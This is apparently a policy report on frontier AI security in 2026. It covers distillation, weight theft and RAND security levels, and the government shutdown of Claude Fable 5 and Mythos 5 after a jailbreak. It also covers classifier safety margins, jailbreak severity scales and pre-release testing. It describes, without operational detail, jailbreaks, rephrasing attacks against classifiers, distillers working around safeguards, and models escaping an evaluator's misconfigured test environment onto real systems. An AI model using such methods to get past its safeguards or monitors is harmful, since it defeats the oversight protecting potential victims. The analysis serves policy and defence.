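- In July the commerce ministry denied that Moonshot had distilled American models to build its Kimi K3, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) translates the statement.
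- In September the foreign ministry dismissed the agencies' advisory and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the ministry did not address any of the specific allegations.

### Whether a copy can hack

Anthropic did not list hacking among the skills the three companies targeted, and it did not measure how much the companies' models gained. But Mythos Preview's hacking skill grew out of general abilities similar to those the companies targeted, so copying those abilities probably also transfers some ability to find and exploit flaws.

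A distilled copy is unlikely to match the original model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Safety classifiers also block many of the answers that would best teach a model to write exploits.

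A distiller can partly get around this. Anthropic says some campaigns collect practice tasks rather than answers. Software can score a hacking exercise by checking whether the program crashed or revealed a secret. A distiller whose model has already copied good programming skills could then train it on such exercises without any more help from Claude.

Anthropic told the senators that distillation would help China reach Mythos Preview's level sooner. In the passages that Euronext reports, it did not say how much sooner, and it has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors. Meserole raises the more immediate problem that distillation transfers abilities without the safeguards, so any criminal can use the copy if its developer publishes the weights.

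### Stolen weights and RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Each of the five security levels is defined by the kind of attacker the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
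| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on a standard operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, limiting who can access them and watching for insider threats. It thought nobody could reach the fifth security level at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

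Developers have aimed lower. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new protections should stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that targeted the company specifically from that claim. This target is close to RAND's third level, but weaker on insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended the second level for models that could give significant help to cyberattackers, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. Neither company claimed that it could keep out a determined state.

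One of Anthropic's protections limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this gives the security team time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte.

No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public by December 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, since a spy agency would keep such a theft secret and the developer might never find out. Weights have leaked in less serious cases. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Both leaks probably began with legitimate access, as the Discord group's did.

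In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to test Anthropic's defences under a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found a way into Anthropic's business systems in that time. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which retells a Washington Post report, adds that Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to a flaw in a commercial tool that many companies use.

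Cathedral's researchers saw salary details, meeting notes and Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic said the researchers had not accessed the weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security. It is unclear whether Cathedral tried to reach the weights. Internal conversations could still help a thief find a model, as the Mercor data had helped the Discord group.

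### Security standards and reporting duties

A law could require developers to reach a particular RAND level before they train or release a cyber-capable model. Meserole argues that much of the work is ordinary security, such as access controls, monitoring and penetration testing. To prevent another case like the Discord group's, the standard would also have to cover contractors.

The higher levels would slow research. People who retrain a model or study its internal workings need the weights, and rules that limit copies or require a second person's approval delay them. Safety researchers do much of this work. The highest levels would also make it harder to serve customers, because a model that answers requests over the internet cannot run on an isolated network. For cyber-capable models, the third level seems a reasonable minimum because so many criminals would want to steal them. If no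 developer can keep out the most capable states, a law requiring it would amount to a ban on these models.

A cheaper option would be to require developers to report unauthorised access to a regulator within a set time, so that other companies could check for the same weakness. Anthropic informed federal officials about Cathedral, but the public learned about the Discord group from the press. Companies would first need the clearer legal guidance that Meserole wants on antitrust law, export law and whether the government might have to publish what they report. A reporting duty also would not help with thefts that the developer has not noticed.

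Distillation needs different rules. In an April memo, the White House promised to share intelligence with developers and look for ways to punish distillers, but it announced no sanctions (The Next Web, 2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs. A House committee has advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026).

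A broad ban on distillation would restrict legitimate work. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and that academics commonly distil companies' models for research. Honest researchers already face stricter checks, because Anthropic tightened those on its education, security research and startup accounts after distillers exploited them.

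### The 2025 export rule on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first US export control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with an exception for companies based in the US and certain allied countries. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

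Most of the requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The rule would have made it harder for a developer to put its weights in a poorly protected data centre abroad. It would not have stopped a thief willing to break into a data centre, who would simply not apply for an export licence. It would not have stopped the Discord group or the distillers either, because neither obtained any weights. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export controls, told Fortune (2026). An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model. Wolf thought Congress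 might now update the law, for instance through a bill on remote access.

### The cost to hiring and outside testing

Export controls can also restrict whom a company employs, because US law may treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models covered the company's own non-American staff, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). A permanent rule like this would be very costly for AI companies, which recruit worldwide. Limiting how many people can access the weights, whatever their nationality, would protect better against theft by insiders and cost less.

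Outside testing is harder to protect. The Discord group gained access through a contractor that evaluates models. Testers often need a version without the usual safeguards, which is also the version a thief would most want. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different failure, in which Claude models running without cyber safeguards reached real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured.

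Developers could respond to the risk of theft by admitting fewer testers, but then the public would have to rely more on the developers' own results. They could instead require testers to work on the developers' systems under close monitoring, which would reduce the risk but also let developers see what the testers were looking for.

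## The US government orders Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department acted after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, the model Anthropic had released to the public. It lifted the controls on 30 June, once Anthropic had blocked the technique and promised to work more closely with the government. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could get from weaker models. The government has said little about its evidence.

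### From release to shutdown and back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Amazon's researchers soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Other companies gave similar warnings, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter cutting off access to the models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts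 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Americans could legally have continued using the models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

After two weeks of talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote a letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He did not mention Fable 5 in the letter, but four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

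| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The same US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for others |

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but probably came back first because the government could approve its users by name. Fable 5 was open to the public, and nobody could vet everyone, so it had to wait for better safeguards.

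Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with officials on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power to test them.

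The shutdown interrupted defensive work too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. The EU spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, then lost it within days of getting an offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, so some defenders may have been able to switch to an older one.

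### What the jailbreak gave its users

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the day the letter arrived. The company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor flaws, all already known.

By 30 June Anthropic had reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and it gave a fuller account. Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities and, for one of them, written code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic had not mentioned that code in its first statement.

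Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model it tested could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models. If this is right, these particular abilities remained available through other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Anthropic did not explain how it had prompted the weaker models, and a model finds a flaw more easily when someone points it at the right piece of code. The test also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, while officials may have worried more about what the technique could find in other software. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but outsiders cannot check this without the report.

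Officials said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

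CAISI tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and their replacement, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". The researchers must have tested the replacement during the talks, because it did not exist before then, but neither Anthropic nor Kessler has said when they tested the original. If they had done so by 12 June, the order is harder to understand. The assessment Anthropic reports is about the safeguards in general, so it does not show how dangerous Amazon's technique was.

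Other tests of the safeguards gave mixed results. Before the release, government and private testers spent thousands of hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by agents within days. Anthropic apparently did not count this jailbreak as universal.

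In late July the safety non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates what it would cost an attacker to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the testers' attacks, but the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. By then Fable 5 had its new safeguards, so the result is only indirect evidence about the version that the government restricted.

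Amazon's jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and whose users Anthropic had chosen. The White House's reported suspicion about a China-linked group would explain this better, though Anthropic said officials had not raised that suspicion.

### Treating access to a model as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, but this one covered everyone who was not American.

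Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the department gave. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on military-intelligence end users. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

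When a programmer in Canada sends a question to Fable 5, the model stays on its server and the programmer gets back text. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export, provided that no source code or technology was transferred. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, when the bureau treated such access as an export that needed a licence.

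Mayer Brown's lawyers found the department's view of the model itself equally new. Export law defines technology as information, such as a blueprint for a missile part, that is necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The department did not identify the item for which Fable 5 was necessary. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had controlled only model weights, which Anthropic's customers never received.

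The order's worldwide scope was also a legal stretch. There was some factual basis for invoking the military-intelligence rule, since a hostile intelligence service might well want a model that can find zero-days. But the rule concerns particular countries, and the lawyers knew of no precedent for using it against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power. If the bureau already has it, many other businesses could need licences, including any company whose foreign customers use an AI security tool online. Mayer Brown also suggests a narrower reading, that the department was reacting to what these two models could produce and did not mean to claim authority over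 AI models in general.

Legion LegalTech, a US company and Anthropic customer that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It was building Fable 5 into its products, and its developers in Canada lost access. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports its argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion also argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

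Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether the order was legal. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers warns that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until there are clear rules. The department can use the same theory again, and the next customer to object will have to file a new lawsuit. A court may also struggle to rule in time if the government lifts each order within weeks.

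### The safety margin and its false alarms

Fable 5's main protection against misuse is a set of safety classifiers. Anthropic trains them to sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, hiding from security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
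| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

Anthropic deliberately blocks much of the third category. Classifiers make mistakes, so one that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would let some attacks through. Anthropic therefore sets a stricter cut-off and accepts that it will also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

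The margin also limits what a jailbreak can do. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier only reaches requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution, and would need a better technique to get help with malware. Anthropic considers Amazon's jailbreak, and all the others reported by 30 June, to be minor ones of this kind.

The line between the second and third categories is hard to apply. It depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, but a classifier has to apply it before anyone knows which flaw Fable 5 will find. The line also moves each time a rival releases a better model, because other models can then find more flaws.

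To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expects the answers to be too vague to help an attacker. But the new classifier interrupts ordinary programming and debugging more often, and Anthropic did not say by how much.

Such errors add up quickly. Suppose that people send a model 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones.

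| Invented example | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The classifier blocks 990 attacks and 49,950 legitimate requests, so about 98% of what it blocks is harmless. This happens because honest users vastly outnumber attackers, so even a small error rate blocks many of them.

Suppose the developer then widens the margin, so that the classifier catches 99.9% of attacks but wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate requests. It stops nine more attacks and blocks another 49,950 legitimate requests, or 5,550 for each extra attack stopped. That could be worth it if one of the nine would have shut down a hospital, but not if the attackers could get the same help from a weaker model.

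In this example, the classifier stops 99% of all attacks. Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers only the one technique that Amazon reported, so it does not measure how well the classifier stops other techniques.

When Fable 5 flags a harmless request by mistake, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which disrupts the user's work less than an outright refusal would. But Opus 4.8 is one of the weaker models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so someone who tries Amazon's technique today may still learn about the same flaws unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. Passing these requests to Opus 4.8 is reasonable if Anthropic is right that the technique was harmless, but in that case the new classifier did more to satisfy the government than to stop attackers.

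Attackers can also rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt in the invented example had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic therefore also looks for misuse after the model has answered. When it released Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this hurt its relations with them. By September it had a system for business customers that combines automatic monitoring with no data retention, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

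*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for a form of monitoring in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after it responds. On Fable 5 this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. It misses more than the classifier in the invented example, but its false alarms affect honest users much less because they already have their answers. The drawback is that attackers also receive their answers before the assessment takes place.

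### Grading jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed method for judging how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. Anthropic started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in July it published an early version that scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
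| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or the finder has kept it secret | It is already public |

The total puts the jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak that works only occasionally has still revealed a critical, unknown flaw in widely used software.

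Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is automatically CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. It would have been serious if a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

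The jailbreak that led to the order would also be rated CJS-0, going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. Anthropic drafted the scale just after arguing that this jailbreak was trivial, so that rating is unsurprising. The principle is still sound, because a jailbreak does little harm if it only unlocks capabilities attackers already have. But a jailbreak's grade can then fall without anyone fixing it, because another developer has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

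CNAS proposed a rival set of criteria on 26 June. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, largely correspond to Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or an agent's long task. This is a useful addition, since some attackers in 2025 and 2026 relied on agents that worked for hours. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on models from across the industry, a test that would have settled much of the argument over Fable 5.

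Who does the grading may matter more than the exact criteria. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he adds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it restored the model.

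The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In November the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three belong, proposed its own scale for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The proposed scale grades jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how widely they work and how easy they are to use, criteria close to those in Anthropic's draft. An industry scale would prevent another dispute like June's only if the government also accepted it.

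### Whether the order was justified

The best argument for the order is that the department needed to act quickly. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. If Amazon's technique had unlocked the model's full abilities, attackers everywhere could have had the same abilities Anthropic was giving to a few vetted partners, and each day of investigation would have given them more time to use them. The risk was real, since Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. An export control took effect the same evening, and the department could reverse it if the danger turned out to be small. The department also had few alternatives. Just Security suggests that one-off private letters may be its only tool unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI.

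This justifies a short pause better than 18 days of controls. The comparison with weaker models was an obvious early check, and Anthropic had already made a version of it by the evening of 12 June. Officials could also have asked Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 voluntarily while they checked, though it is unclear whether they did. CNAS writes that the department acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access", whereas Anthropic says it received no specific details of the concern. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking which account was right (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

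The four also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release anything, because every model has some. That is probably true, but nobody outside the government knows whether the government applied that standard. This is the most serious problem with the order, because other developers could not have worked out from the news in June what to fix to avoid a similar letter.

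Kessler confirmed in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order. He said that "is-informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This may be a good answer for the military-intelligence rule, but the Commerce Department also relied on its power over emerging technologies. The four representatives pointed out that the law requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging. The department learned from public comments that its 2015 proposal to control intrusion software would obstruct the reporting of flaws, but nobody had a chance to warn it that this order would cut off defenders.

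Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic for political reasons. In February the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to receive that label, and the two were still fighting over it in court. The public evidence for a political motive is weak. The warning came from Amazon, which sells Claude to its own cloud customers, and the government restored both models in under three weeks. That month the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, though this was a request rather than an order. Publishing the reasons for the Anthropic order would have done more to answer the suspicion than Lutnick's post on X, which said vaguely that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

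The order damaged foreign trust in American AI. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own AI. Chatham House adds that restricting foreign access shuts out foreign safety institutes, which weakens the evidence that governments share. One of those institutes, AISI, had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours. Excluding some of the best testers makes it less likely that the developer will learn of the next serious jailbreak before an attacker does.

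By 16 June, Kahn (2026) had concluded in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the US now had a licensing regime for frontier AI and did not want to admit it. Kessler's testimony a month later supports this. Officially, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June lets companies choose whether to show the government their models before release. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not show it.

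## The US executive order on testing models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order set up a voluntary scheme for AI developers to let the government test their most capable hacking models before release. It also created a clearinghouse for software flaws and promised help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Officials finished the testing rules by August but would not publish them. Before the rules existed, OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

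### What the order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers.

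Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not the public release, although news reports often describe the period simply as 30 days before release. The order does not set how long partners have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

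Voluntary testing predated the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major models before and after release. The order gave the main decision to an intelligence agency and only a consulting role to the institute.

The order also states that nothing in its section on testing authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says this rules out a regulator that approves AI models the way the US approves drugs, but adds that the benchmark is what such a regulator would need. The clause is narrower than that reading suggests, because it means only that this section creates no power to license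 models. It does not stop officials from using powers they have under other laws, such as export controls.

### The draft Trump rejected

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The main objection seems to have been that the draft was too close to regulation. A leaked text gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the most important change was cutting this to 30 days.

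BGR, a lobbying firm, considers the signed version a workable start. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* supports the order because it brings more uniformity to the early access that companies had already begun giving defenders through programmes like OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

### The clearinghouse and help for small organisations

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a vulnerability clearinghouse with CISA, the NSA, AI companies and infrastructure operators. It is meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches. These tasks address some of the problems that overwhelmed maintainers after Project Glasswing.

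The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures and did not name the companies involved. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a reporting tool that CISA and the Treasury launched in August, which identifies duplicates and helps with validation.

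Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful, since many of the reports maintainers had received were less urgent than Claude's severity ratings suggested. But better prioritisation would not give volunteers more time to write the patches.

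Gold Eagle's funding and legal basis are also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it. Companies share information with it under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some legal liability and was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). In August the Senate voted to extend the law, but only until 11 December.

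The order's promise to small organisations is vaguer. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, "facilitate access" to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order provided no new money for this. It directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants for applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities, but few rural hospitals develop such tools.

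The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeats the promise but gives no budget or target. The July announcement of Gold Eagle mentions none of the three groups.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August it held meetings to go through the text with selected companies. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

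The order classifies only the benchmark. It does not require officials to keep the framework secret or to publish it. Protect Democracy quotes an unnamed White House official who told reporters that the government would not "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified.

People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the government's review, the models stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, because an early version might behave differently from the one the public gets.

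Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text in August, along with the names of the participating companies and the scheme's legal basis. It sued four government bodies on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the White House science office soon sent 132 pages but had blacked out nearly all the useful parts.

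The two sides then reached an agreement over the documents, but as of early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office withheld all 30 of its records, totaling 60 pages, partly on national security grounds, according to the description of its letter in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026).

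### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company with 80 employees trains a closed model that turns out to be very good at finding zero-days. The company wasn't invited to the August meetings, but it wants to follow the rules, so it looks them up.

| Step | What the company can find out | What it cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| It asks whether the model is covered | The NSA's director decides | **Classified:** the tests and the threshold |
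| It gives the government access | The review lasts up to 30 days | **Unpublished:** when the 30 days start, whether officials can extend them, what they may do with the model |
| It chooses trusted partners with officials | Both sides take part in the choice | **Unpublished:** who qualifies, how long they have the model before the public |
| Officials find a problem | Nothing | **Unpublished, if a rule exists:** what counts as a problem, whether the company can appeal |
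| It releases the model | The order requires no licence | **Unpublished, if a rule exists:** what happens if officials still object |

The company therefore cannot tell its customers when the model will be available. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that the company should be free to release the model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This rule matters more than the exact number of days, because 30 days is only an estimate if officials can restart or extend the review.

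De Mooy also wants each review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, with a written explanation and a right of appeal to another authority. These are ordinary protections in export control, aviation and drug regulation.

The choice of partners could have larger effects than the test. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had access to restricted models by early August and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. A company with access can repair its software before its competitors know what the new model can find. The order gives the developer a say in the choice, but a small developer would have little leverage if officials insisted on their own candidates.

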